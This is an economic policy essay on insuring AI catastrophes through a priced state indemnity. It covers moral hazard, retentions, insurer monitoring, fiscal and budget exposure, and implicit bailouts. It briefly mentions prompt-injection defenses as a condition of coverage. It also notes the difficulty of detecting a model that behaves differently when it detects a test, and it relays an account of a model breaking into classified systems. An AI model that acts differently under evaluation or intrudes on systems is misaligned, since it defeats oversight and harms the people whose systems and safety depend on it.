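Each rival would then gain $112.5 million a year if the developer adopted the safety measures. Together they would gain $450 million, so they could pay the full $400 million cost and still come out ahead. But each would prefer to let the other three pay, and the rivals may not know which safeguards the developer lacks.

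American reactor owners already shared the cost of large accidents before Three Mile Island. Trout notes that they created a mutual insurer and an effective system of self-regulation only after that accident, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The prospect of sharing costs had apparently not been enough to prompt these steps. It is hard to tell from this one case whether the accident or the advance premiums made the difference.

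Companies that share the cost of accidents may also help each other hide mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

Recoupment weakens the link between causing harm and paying for it. If the four rivals pay equal shares, the safest of them owes as much as the most reckless. The state could base the shares on risk, but it would need the same ratings it struggled to produce for the premium. Trout also cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that found signs of moral hazard among insurers in the American terrorism program, compared with similar programs in other countries. He expects the worst moral hazard from funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per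 barrel.

### Excluding reckless developers

Private insurers can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. A state that wanted to protect victims would instead pay them first and then sue the reckless developer to recover the money, as it could if the developer had made a false disclosure.

The threat of such a lawsuit adds nothing if paying the retention would already take all the developer's assets, so it works better with a lower retention. Suppose the retention is $20 billion, the developer has $50 billion, and a court would certainly consider it reckless to operate without the safety measures. Without them, the developer would risk all $50 billion and expect to lose $500 million a year. With them, it would risk only the $20 billion retention, at an expected cost of $140 million a year. The measures save it $360 million a year before any change in the fee, so an *f* of 7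 percent is enough. If the developer sees only an even chance that a court would find it reckless, the required *f* rises to 35 percent.

The rule would therefore be powerful if everyone knew what counted as reckless. But courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could limit its customers' liability by keeping industry standards low. A few AI developers might also want low standards if recklessness meant falling far below common practice. They would also have a reason not to record evidence of known dangers.

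### Safety conditions and inspections

The state could also make the $400 million safety measures a condition of the indemnity, as a license might. Many cyber insurers already make coverage conditional on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

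Conditions of coverage need regular checks. Trout reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires but now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. Continuous scanning suits AI better than a yearly inspection because a developer can change a model or its safeguards at any time. But some catastrophic risks would be hard to scan for, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

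Conditions on the indemnity fail when the state requires the wrong safeguards or accepts paperwork as proof of compliance. They also need a penalty for violations, but cancelling the indemnity could leave victims uncompensated. The state could instead stop the training run or raise the developer's fee as soon as it discovers a violation.

Conditions and premiums have an advantage over the other tools because they apply before a catastrophe. The state can collect a retention, coinsurance, a clawback or a recoupment charge only if the payer survives.

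### When insurance makes companies safer

All these tools are meant to offset moral hazard, but a developer without insurance may already take too little care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks whether insurance can make a company safer than it would be without any.

He starts with the care that the company takes when it is uninsured. That may be less than society would want, for example because the company cannot pay for the harm it causes or because it underestimates the danger. Insurance lowers care through moral hazard and raises it through pricing, monitoring and safety rules, so it reduces harm only if the increase is larger. If the company already took the right amount of care, insurance could not improve on it.

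Trout found large shortfalls among frontier AI developers, and he blamed competition and overconfidence more than inability to pay. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would not act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. This argument appeals to intuition, and an $80 billion reserve would still cover less than half of the $200 billion loss.

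Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about as many wanted it prioritized more, but fewer wanted "much more". He infers that companies especially neglect catastrophic risks. The survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' spending, so it supports his inference only indirectly. He also cites news reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and that OpenAI disbanded a team working on the control of future superhuman systems.

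If Trout is right about competition, even a perfect premium may not be enough. Suppose the safety measures delay a model's release, and the delay costs the developer $300 million a year in profits that go to a rival. The measures now cost it $700 million, more than the $600 million it could save. Society loses much less from the delay, because most of the profits have only moved to the rival. Trout acknowledges that fair premiums alone would not remove this distortion. A safety condition that applied to every developer would work better, since none could gain customers by skipping the measures, although competitors in countries without the condition still could.

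Overconfidence affects the choice between a retention and a fee. Suppose the developer's founder believes the danger is a tenth of its true size. The founder then values the $150 million saving on the developer's own losses at $15 million, and buys the measures only if *f* is at least 86 percent. With no retention, the threshold stays at 67 percent, because the developer must pay the fee whatever the founder believes.

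If the developer recognizes a fraction *b* of any true change in risk, and *d* is again the reduction in yearly probability, its perceived gain from a safeguard is

*d × (b·K + f·(L − K))*

Raising the retention therefore helps only if *b* is greater than *f* and the developer can pay. A high retention makes sense if developers understand their own risks better than the state does, and a low one makes sense if they know more than the state but deceive themselves about the risks.

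Developers may underestimate the risks they take. Trout cites research that start-up founders tend to be unusually optimistic and willing to take risks. He also expects a "winner's curse", in which the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more practice with rare disasters, and regulators make them plan for such losses. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. A government agency would not automatically have the same experience or discipline.

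### Doubts about insurers as regulators

Private insurers would affect a public indemnity even if the state charged its own fee, because the developer might insure its retention. Suppose an insurer covers the first $20 billion of the $50 billion retention and charges a premium that ignores the developer's safeguards. The safeguards then save the developer $90 million on its own losses instead of $150 million, and the state's fee needs an *f* of 69 percent, which is slightly worse than having no retention.

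Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that ordinary insurers will do much to prevent this. As Trout relays their argument, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses.

The argument about competition does not apply to a state that is the only seller of catastrophe insurance. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance by Gebhard Kirchgässner as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention. But house fires are common enough for an insurer to learn which precautions work, and an agency covering AI catastrophes would have no such experience.

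Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reach a similar conclusion from cyber insurance, arguing that insurers are "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in ways that make companies reduce them. They found that cyber premiums depend heavily on a company's size and industry, which are easy to verify, and much less on the quality of its security. In the example's terms, *f* is close to zero for a new safeguard.

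Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers' loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) was only 32.4 percent. But an insurer can collect the right total even if it misprices each customer's premium. Trout concedes this and says crude premiums would still discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. That would be useful, but crude premiums would not persuade a developer to spend $400 million on safety.

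In another article by people at Trout's company, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist similarly concede that insurers cannot effectively reward good behavior until they can model a technology's risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff's most worrying evidence is that, after a cyberattack, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. The lawyers do this because people harmed by the attack could use the findings to prove negligence. The company may then owe less, but it also learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

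Trout accepts this criticism and proposes changes to the law. If victims did not have to prove negligence, developers and insurers would gain less by hiding it. He says laws requiring companies to report data breaches have led cyber insurers to focus more on preventing harm. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A state could do the same, but it should not delay payments to victims while investigators finish.

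### Measured effects on accidents

Studies of other kinds of insurance show that monitoring can reduce accidents. Trout describes research by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman on American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to agree, and those who agreed became 30 percent safer once the monitoring began. The drivers were offered the discount and the monitoring together, so the result doesn't show how well either would work alone.

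The results are less encouraging without such monitoring. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence in 2004 that car insurance made drivers less careful. But studies comparing American states have not shown conclusively that accidents increase when victims claim from their own insurer instead of suing the driver at fault.

Environmental insurance is a closer comparison, because a polluter may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Trout reports that insurance seems to reduce large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling found that requiring insurance can improve outcomes when companies could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. But studies of frequent, minor pollution have found that insurance either increases the harm or reduces it only slightly. One likely reason for the difference is that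 insurers inspect customers more carefully when a single claim could be very large.

After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, workers' compensation insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout credits them with a 50 percent fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But machinery, working conditions and labor law also changed over that period, so insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

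None of these results isolates the effect of a larger retention. Experience rating, which raises a customer's premium after it makes claims, also works poorly when claims arrive long after the conduct that caused them. Asbestos victims often sued decades after their exposure, when a higher premium could no longer change what the company had done. An AI developer's first claim might likewise come only after the catastrophe that higher premiums were meant to prevent.

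Moral hazard may also be weaker when the event is rare. In experiments by Jantsje Mol and colleagues, insurance reduced people's care by less when a loss was very unlikely. Trout suggests that people may not have been paying attention to such risks in the first place. If AI developers behave similarly, neither an indemnity nor a large retention would do much to change how careful they are. A premium would be harder for them to ignore because they would have to pay it every year.

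## What the state would owe and whether it could pay

Developers would pay premiums every year, while the state might owe nothing for a decade and then owe far more than it had collected. If the program covered four developers like the one in the $200 billion example, each with a 1 percent yearly risk and $150 billion of state cover, their premiums would total $6 billion a year.

### Ten years of premiums

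Four developers operating for ten years give the state 40 chances of a claim. If their risks are independent, and any developer that fails makes way for a similar one, the chance of at least one claim is

*1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%*

Ten years of premiums, without interest, total $60 billion, or 40 percent of one claim. The premium is correct on average, because the state expects 0.4 claims in ten years, at a total cost of $60 billion. But over those ten years the state will pay nothing if there is no claim, and at least $150 billion if there is a claim with the full $200 billion in losses. A fund built from the premiums would need 25 years to reach $150 billion, and there is a 63 percent chance of a claim before then.

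The table shows what happens if the true risk is five times higher than the estimate used to set the premium, or if a single event makes all four developers liable at once. The second case could occur if criminals found an attack that works on every model.

| Yearly risk | Chance of paying within ten years | Average payments over ten years | Cost of one event to the state | Share covered by ten years of premiums |
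|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each developer, independent | 33% | $60 billion | $150 billion | 40% |
| 5% for each developer, independent | 87% | $300 billion | $150 billion | 40% |
| 1% for one event that strikes all four | 10% | $60 billion | $600 billion | 10% |
| 5% for one event that strikes all four | 40% | $300 billion | $600 billion | 10% |

If the true risk is 5 percent and the developers are independent, the state has a 60 percent chance of paying at least two claims. If a shared event caused catastrophes at all four developers, the state could owe $600 billion in one year. A premium based on expected payouts would not reflect this possibility, because shared events leave the average payment unchanged. With independent risks of 1 percent, the chance of all four developers causing a catastrophe in the same year is 1 in 100 million.

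*Contingent Financial Liabilities of the Federal Government* (Gay, 2023) explains several measures of such promises used by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for Congress. The covered amount is the face value of the insurance, here $600 billion. The allowance for losses is roughly what the government expects to lose, here $6 billion for a year of cover. Both figures are accurate, so a supporter of the program could quote the $6 billion and an opponent the $600 billion.

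### The bill against public finances

The United States could borrow $150 billion to pay a claim. Total federal liabilities were $23.9 trillion in September 2017, according to GAO's *Fiscal Exposures* (2019). One claim of that size would have increased them by 0.6 percent, and four would have increased them by 2.5 percent. The percentages would be smaller today because federal debt has grown.

The government has also paid bills of this size before. In 2008 it took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee much of the country's mortgage debt, and by August 2018 the Treasury had given them $191.4 billion. The Paycheck Protection Program cost more than all four AI claims together.

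Losses in some published catastrophe scenarios would exceed the limit of the state's cover. Carpenter and colleagues cite an attack on nuclear power plants costing $240 billion, which would leave about $40 billion unpaid above a $50 billion retention and $150 billion of state cover. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from the coronavirus pandemic in the United States at over $10 trillion. An equally bad AI-assisted pandemic would cost at least 50 times as much as the catastrophe in the example.

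### Why the bill would come at a bad time

The government would have to pay just as its tax revenue fell. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only $56 billion was loss of life and property. Most of the rest was economic activity that people and businesses gave up out of fear. An indemnity would not cover most losses of that kind, but the government would still lose the taxes it would have collected on the activity.

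American output is about $29 trillion a year. If an AI catastrophe reduced it by 3 percent and the federal government still collected its usual 17 cents in tax per dollar of output, revenue would fall by about $150 billion in a year, as much as the claim. Spending on unemployment and other benefits would rise at the same time.

A fall in share prices could deepen the loss. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI would also reduce revenue from taxes on investment gains.

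CBO's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* explains why a promise that comes due in bad years costs taxpayers more than its average payout. People find a cost harder to bear when their incomes are low, so a large deficit in a bad year does more harm than an equally large surplus in a good year does good.

Smaller countries would reach their limits much sooner. In a country with output of $500 billion a year, a single $150 billion claim would equal 30 percent of output. If the government collects 40 percent of output in tax, the claim would take nine months of revenue. The United States borrows in its own currency, and investors usually buy its bonds in a crisis, but a small country may have to borrow in a foreign currency from lenders who are unsure it can repay.

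Iceland faced a similar problem in 2008, when its largest banks failed with debts several times its GDP. Its deposit guarantee fund could not repay British and Dutch savers, and Icelandic voters twice rejected deals to repay the governments that had compensated those savers. A small country that indemnified a developer with customers around the world might also owe most of the money to foreigners.

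In 2022, American states' public property insurance programs covered $837 billion of property and collected $5 billion in premiums, according to National Affairs' *Insuring against Catastrophic Risk*. Their coverage was about 167 times their premiums, compared with 100 times for the AI program. But even a severe hurricane leaves most insured houses standing, whereas one AI catastrophe could use up a developer's entire coverage.

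### How the budget would record the promise

The federal budget records most activities on a cash basis, counting money when the government receives or pays it. The AI program would therefore appear to earn $6 billion in every year without a claim, but it would show a loss of $144 billion in a year with a single claim paid at once.

The budget can omit a promise to cover losses if the government has paid nothing on it. GAO found that the government's potential liability for commercial space launches, up to $3.1 billion for each launch in 2017, had never appeared in the budget.

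Cash accounting also hid losses on deposit insurance in the 1980s. Many banks and savings associations became insolvent well before the government paid their depositors, and *Budgetary Treatment of Deposit Insurance* (1991) attributes the accounting failure to that delay.

When Congress considers a new insurance program, CBO includes expected claims in its estimate, even if most years will have none. For the terrorism program, CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* projected $3.1 billion of extra spending and about $3.5 billion of extra net revenue over ten years. But these estimates generally cover only ten years. If victims of an AI catastrophe received compensation five years after the event, the estimate would include ten years of premiums ($60 billion) but only the claims from catastrophes in the first five years ($30 billion on average). A program that breaks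 even would therefore appear to earn $30 billion.

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation's multiemployer program shows how large the gap can be. *Multiemployer Pensions*, by the budget watchdog CRFB, cited a projected cash shortfall of $9.6 billion through 2028. The program's 2019 deficit, which included payments due much later, was $65.2 billion.

Accrual accounting avoids this problem by recording the expected value of all future payments and receipts when the government makes the commitment, as CBO's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* explains. A third method, fair value, adds a charge for market risk, the risk that losses will come when the economy is weak. For some loans, CBO calculates this charge by multiplying expected losses by a factor based on what investors demand for bearing that risk.

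The table compares the methods for one year of cover, with premiums fixed at $6 billion and fair value assumed to be 1.5 times expected claims. It excludes interest.

| Official estimate of each developer's yearly risk | Cash, if no claim occurs | Accrual | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | gain of $6 billion | gain of $5.4 billion | gain of $5.1 billion |
| 1% | gain of $6 billion | zero | cost of $3 billion |
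| 5% | gain of $6 billion | cost of $24 billion | cost of $39 billion |

CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* uses two methods to value $1.9 trillion of new federal loans and loan guarantees. Over their lifetime, the official accrual method shows a saving of $15.3 billion, while fair value shows a cost of $51.9 billion. Both methods use the same projected payments, so the $67.2 billion difference comes from fair value's charge for market risk.

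Fair value suits an AI indemnity better than the other methods because a claim would probably coincide with a weak economy. But an official who wanted the program to look profitable could assume a low probability of a claim, and nobody could prove it wrong. CBO has revised its estimates for terrorism insurance without any claims to learn from. In 2007 it projected $7.7 billion of spending for a seven-year extension, according to CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, and in 2015 it projected $3.1 billion for ten years. The two figures are not directly comparable because insurers bore more of the risk by 2015.

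CBO considers the case for accrual accounting strongest when a commitment is legally firm and the government can pay without further action by Congress. An AI indemnity that depended on a later vote might therefore stay out of the accounts. Congress could still record the indemnity's expected cost, at least as supplementary information. GAO has recommended since 2007 that Congress consider making more use of accrual figures, but Congress had not done so by 2019.

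### Whether the government would pay

A government that can afford a claim may still refuse to pay it, particularly if voters blame the developer. The US law on commercial space launches makes this possible, because the government pays only if Congress appropriates the money after the accident.

A court can enforce a promise to pay that is written into law, even if Congress withholds the money. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 promised to cover part of health insurers' losses in its new markets for three years, but Congress then blocked most of the money. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government still owed the insurers more than $12 billion. By then the insurers had waited years, and injured people and damaged hospitals could not easily wait that long. An AI law could avoid this delay by authorizing the Treasury in advance to pay any valid claim up to the program's ceiling.

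A dedicated fund can provide the same authority, but it gives the federal government less of a reserve than it seems to. The Deposit Insurance Fund, for example, holds Treasury debt, which one part of the government owes another, so the Treasury has to borrow from the public when the fund pays depositors. Gay points out that a loss therefore increases the debt held by the public even when the fund covers the whole loss.

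Because Trout would spend the premiums on public programs such as safety research, the government would have to borrow the full $150 billion for a claim even after ten years of premiums. If it had used the $60 billion to reduce its debt instead, it would owe that much less after paying the claim. The United States could manage either way. A small country would have more reason to save the premiums, and to hold them in foreign assets that would keep their value if its own economy collapsed.

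The government could also reduce the value of what it pays, without openly breaking its promise, by paying slowly. If it spread $150 billion over ten equal yearly payments and interest rates were 4 percent, victims would receive the equivalent of about $122 billion today, a cut of 19 percent. The law should therefore set a deadline for payment and require interest on late payments.

The government might also fail to recover the money later. The terrorism program's surcharges should more than repay the government on average, but Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, warn that the government could lose money if an attack led Congress to change the surcharges. After an AI catastrophe, the surviving developers would likewise have reason to ask for relief, and Congress has already cancelled $16 billion of the flood program's debt.

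### Whether the ceiling would hold

If damages exceeded the government's ceiling, officials would have to choose between leaving victims unpaid and spending more than they had promised. Moore's *The Financial Condition of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation’s Multiemployer Program* described the same choice when the program was heading for insolvency. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reported that insolvency would cut benefits by an average of 17 percent, and by about 80 percent for the most underfunded plans. Congress provided the money in 2021 even though the law did not require it to.

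The government also protected deposits above the insurance limit in 2023 and rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without having promised to. The pressure to pay was unusually strong in all these cases, so they don't show that every limit fails. The flood program, for instance, still insures a house for no more than $250,000. A limit seems easier to defend when it affects a few owners of expensive houses than when it would leave millions of people with nothing.

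A ceiling that nobody believes makes the premium too low. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of costing $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of costing $1 trillion, and that the developer pays the first $50 billion. If the state holds to its $150 billion ceiling, its expected payout for a developer with a 1 percent yearly risk is $1.5 billion. If it would really pay everything above the retention, its expected payout is

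*1% × (90% × $150 billion + 10% × $950 billion) = $2.3 billion*

The developer would then get $800 million of free cover each year and have too little reason to stop a $200 billion disaster from growing into a $1 trillion one. The state could charge for the extra cover, but that would come close to admitting that the ceiling was meaningless.

The law would work better if it set in advance how victims would share a limited sum. If valid claims came to $400 billion and the developer and the state together had $200 billion, each victim could receive half of what they were owed. Paying claims in the order they arrived would be quicker, but people whose illnesses appeared years later might get nothing unless the law held back part of the money for them. Even a fair rule would leave half of the damage unpaid, though Congress could vote for more money at any time.

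### A catastrophe that disables the state

The indemnity depends on taxpayers still being able to pay, courts still being able to judge claims and people still accepting the currency. Any of these conditions could fail in a catastrophe well short of human extinction. Trout notes that if humanity did go extinct, governments would be as judgment-proof as companies.

The easiest case to imagine is an attack on government computers in which an AI model destroys tax and bank records, which might leave the government willing to pay but unable to tell who had lost what. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Trout and colleagues relay an account in which the head of the National Security Agency told senators that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Keeping offline copies of tax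 and bank records would make the government's promise to pay more reliable at a modest cost.

A collapse in production would be much harder to prepare for. Creating more dollars would not produce the food, medicine or electricity that victims need. If most taxpayers were also victims, the state would mainly be taxing people to compensate them for their own losses. Aid from abroad could help after a national disaster, though probably not after a global one. A reserve of foreign assets might survive, but even if the state had saved all $60 billion in premiums, it could give each American only about $180.

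## Priced indemnity compared with an expected bailout

Trout argues that a state would probably help after an AI catastrophe even without having promised to, as the United States helped uninsured bank depositors in 2023. Trout concludes that taxpayers already carry the risk and that developers should pay for the protection through a priced indemnity.

Suppose there is an even chance that the state would cover the $150 billion that the developer in the earlier example cannot pay. If the yearly risk of such an accident is 1 percent, the expected bailout costs taxpayers an average of $750 million a year. They get nothing in return, because after the accident it is too late to demand better safeguards.

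### Three kinds of help

People who argue about bailouts often confuse three kinds of help. The state can compensate victims directly and still let the developer go bankrupt. It can pay the damages the developer owes, as an indemnity does. Or it can save a developer or its lenders from financial failure. A developer that borrowed too much to build data centers might need saving even if its models had never hurt anyone.

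Government help weakens a developer's incentive to take care mainly when it reduces what the owners stand to lose. In the example, the safety measures cut expected losses by $150 million a year for a developer with $50 billion of assets. If the state covers only the $150 billion of the $200 billion in damages that the developer can't pay, the developer still loses its own $50 billion, so the saving stays the same. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the state will pay all $200 billion and leave the company intact, the saving falls to $75 million.

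Even if everyone were certain no bailout would come, the saving would be far less than the $600 million the measures are worth to society.

Trout points out that governments can also help through emergency services, cheap loans or generous contracts. He looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency response. But BP, the main company responsible, could afford enormous damages, which a smaller AI developer could not.

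### Measuring an implicit guarantee

A widely expected rescue that no law promises is called an implicit guarantee. Economists can measure one because lenders who expect a rescue accept lower interest. If *p* is a bank's yearly chance of default, *m* the share of their money that lenders would lose and *g* the chance that the state would rescue them, lenders break even when the bank pays them extra interest, above the rate on safe government debt, of

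*s = (1 − g)·p·m*

If a bank has a 2 percent chance of default and its lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, they need 1.2 percentage points of extra interest to break even without a rescue. If they accept 0.9 points, they must think a failing bank has a 25 percent chance of being rescued. On $100 billion of debt, the 0.3-point difference saves the bank $300 million a year. Real lenders also want a reward for bearing risk, so researchers usually compare large banks with smaller ones that seem equally likely to default.

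Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton studied American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012 in *The End of Market Discipline?*. Riskier companies generally paid more to borrow, but this relationship was much weaker for the largest financial institutions. The researchers estimated that these institutions saved an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year in borrowing costs, and more during the financial crisis.

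Large banks' borrowing advantage seems to have shrunk after the financial crisis. All 42 statistical models in a 2014 GAO report showed that larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed that larger banks paid more to borrow from 2011 to 2013. GAO also found signs that the advantage would return if credit risk rose to its 2008 level. An implicit guarantee can therefore be hard to detect while borrowers look safe.

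Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a stronger implicit guarantee. Before 2008, no law made the government responsible for their debts, but most investors assumed it would pay. In a 2005 paper, Wayne Passmore of the Federal Reserve compared their borrowing costs with those of private financial companies and estimated an advantage of about 0.4 percentage points. He valued the whole subsidy at $122 billion to $182 billion and calculated that it lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points.

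In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Treasury agreed in writing to keep them solvent. This protected their lenders, but shareholders lost nearly everything. The following year, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost to the government at $291 billion, based on what a private investor would have charged to take on the companies' commitments.

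The 2008 agreements called for a regular fee to compensate taxpayers for the Treasury's promise, but the Treasury waived it. In 2012 the Treasury replaced the fee with a claim on almost all the companies' profits, which eventually brought in more than the $191.4 billion it had given them. This shows that a government can recover a large sum from later profits if the company survives, but also that it can easily make a written promise and then not charge for it.

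No one appears to have published a similar estimate for frontier AI developers. Evidence from related companies suggests that lenders are not counting on a rescue. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites a Reuters report that insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, cost 13.14 percent of the debt a year. If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, that price implies that they saw at most a 22 percent yearly chance of a default without a rescue. That is very high for a company whose lenders expect the state to save it. But CoreWeave is not a frontier developer, and the state might treat OpenAI differently.

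Even a perfect measurement of this kind would cover only state help for lenders. A developer's bond prices could not show whether the state would compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

### Whether AI developers are too important to fail

Trout gives two conditions for an expected bailout to make AI developers less careful. A catastrophe must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and people must believe the industry is important enough for the government to prop it up. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out disasters such as a failure of critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is becoming more likely.

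The industry's financial ties are evidence that he is right about the second condition. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of fourteen deals since 2023 in which companies invested in their own customers or otherwise financed each other. The deals involved roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of future revenue. One large failure could therefore hurt many other companies. On November 20, 2026, a sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500 down 3.7 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

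Officials have played down the danger to the wider economy. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). In a November interview, he also rejected the suggestion that trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia could spread (CBS News, 2026, *Transcript*). But the government has involved itself in the industry. Horowitz writes that Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive after pressure from President Trump, who then suggested that the government might buy part of the company.

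It is harder to tell how much the military depends on any one developer. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with four AI companies give it alternatives if one fails. In February 2026 the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models, which suggests it did not consider Anthropic irreplaceable.

The best-known argument about an AI bailout was about financing. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for the company's computing investments. She later denied seeking a bailout, but Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the White House's science office for grants, loans or loan guarantees to build up the American AI industry.

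David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace one that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. He had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He explained that he had meant the government's response to disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and said the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

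OpenAI has since discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. *The Doomsday Moat*, published in the opinion newsletter Notes from the Circus, calls this "the architecture of a future bailout" because the government would lose money if OpenAI failed. That prediction is speculative, but a government that owned shares in a developer would have a conflict of interest when setting the developer's premium.

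Sacks's reply exposes a weakness in the second condition. A government can save an industry and still let the company that caused the disaster fail, as the US government protected Fannie Mae's lenders but not its shareholders. Trout himself notes that a catastrophe might lead to a regulatory crackdown, which would make a bailout less likely. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the state would help victims than that a reckless developer's owners can expect to keep their company.

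### What officials say about liability

In September 2026, Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He argued that the best safeguard is to hold labs responsible for the harm they cause. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he repeated the point on CNBC and added that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

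Some of the companies' public requests were narrower than Bessent implied. Days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiver for certain conversations about safety, which is different from protection against victims' lawsuits. But OpenAI had backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

The administration's later actions are less clear. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, say that on November 12 the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They believe this would protect AI developers, while the White House presented it as an update to aging rules. That month the federal AI task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI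 Safety a 'Hoax'*. That would help companies that are attacked, but not necessarily the developer of the AI system involved.

Several proposals in Congress would increase developers' responsibility. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would let victims sue developers under strict liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make such lawsuits easier (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

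House progressives have drafted a resolution against rescuing companies that fail because of their exposure to AI. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it calls for supporting "all harmed Americans instead". The resolution therefore separates compensation from corporate rescue, but it would not bind a later Congress. After a disaster, Congress could repeal even a law against bailouts.

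### The case against a written promise

A written promise could cost taxpayers more than silence, because it turns a possible payment into a certain one. Let *h* be the chance that the state would pay without a promise, and *v* the share of the correct premium that it would collect with one. If the payout would be the same either way, taxpayers gain from the written promise when

*v > 1 − h*

If the chance that the state would pay anyway (*h*) is 50 percent, the premium must cover more than half of the expected payout. If *h* is 90 percent, a tenth is enough, but if *h* is 20 percent, the premium must cover more than 80 percent. Trout's argument is therefore strongest when everyone expects the state to pay, and weakest when Congress is likely to cut the premium.

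Opponents also fear that lawmakers would keep the protection and drop the premium. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, writing in RedState, suggests that large developers may want federal safety rules that only they, and not smaller rivals, could afford to follow, in return for protection from lawsuits. He admits there is "scant evidence" of such a plan.

One of his precedents is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which moved many injury claims into a federal system after lawsuits threatened the vaccine supply. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against pays for the program. The tax is the same for every manufacturer, so it does not reward safer ones.

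Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) warn in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* against repeating Section 230's immunity for internet platforms, which they blame for allowing disinformation and harm to children. A priced indemnity is not immunity, but a developer that lobbied for an indemnity would also have reason to lobby against the price.

An indemnity could also let large developers borrow at lower interest rates. If their rates fell by 0.3 percentage points, as large banks' rates did because of the implicit guarantee, a developer with $100 billion of debt would save $300 million a year. A smaller rival outside the program would not get this benefit, but it would not owe the premium either.

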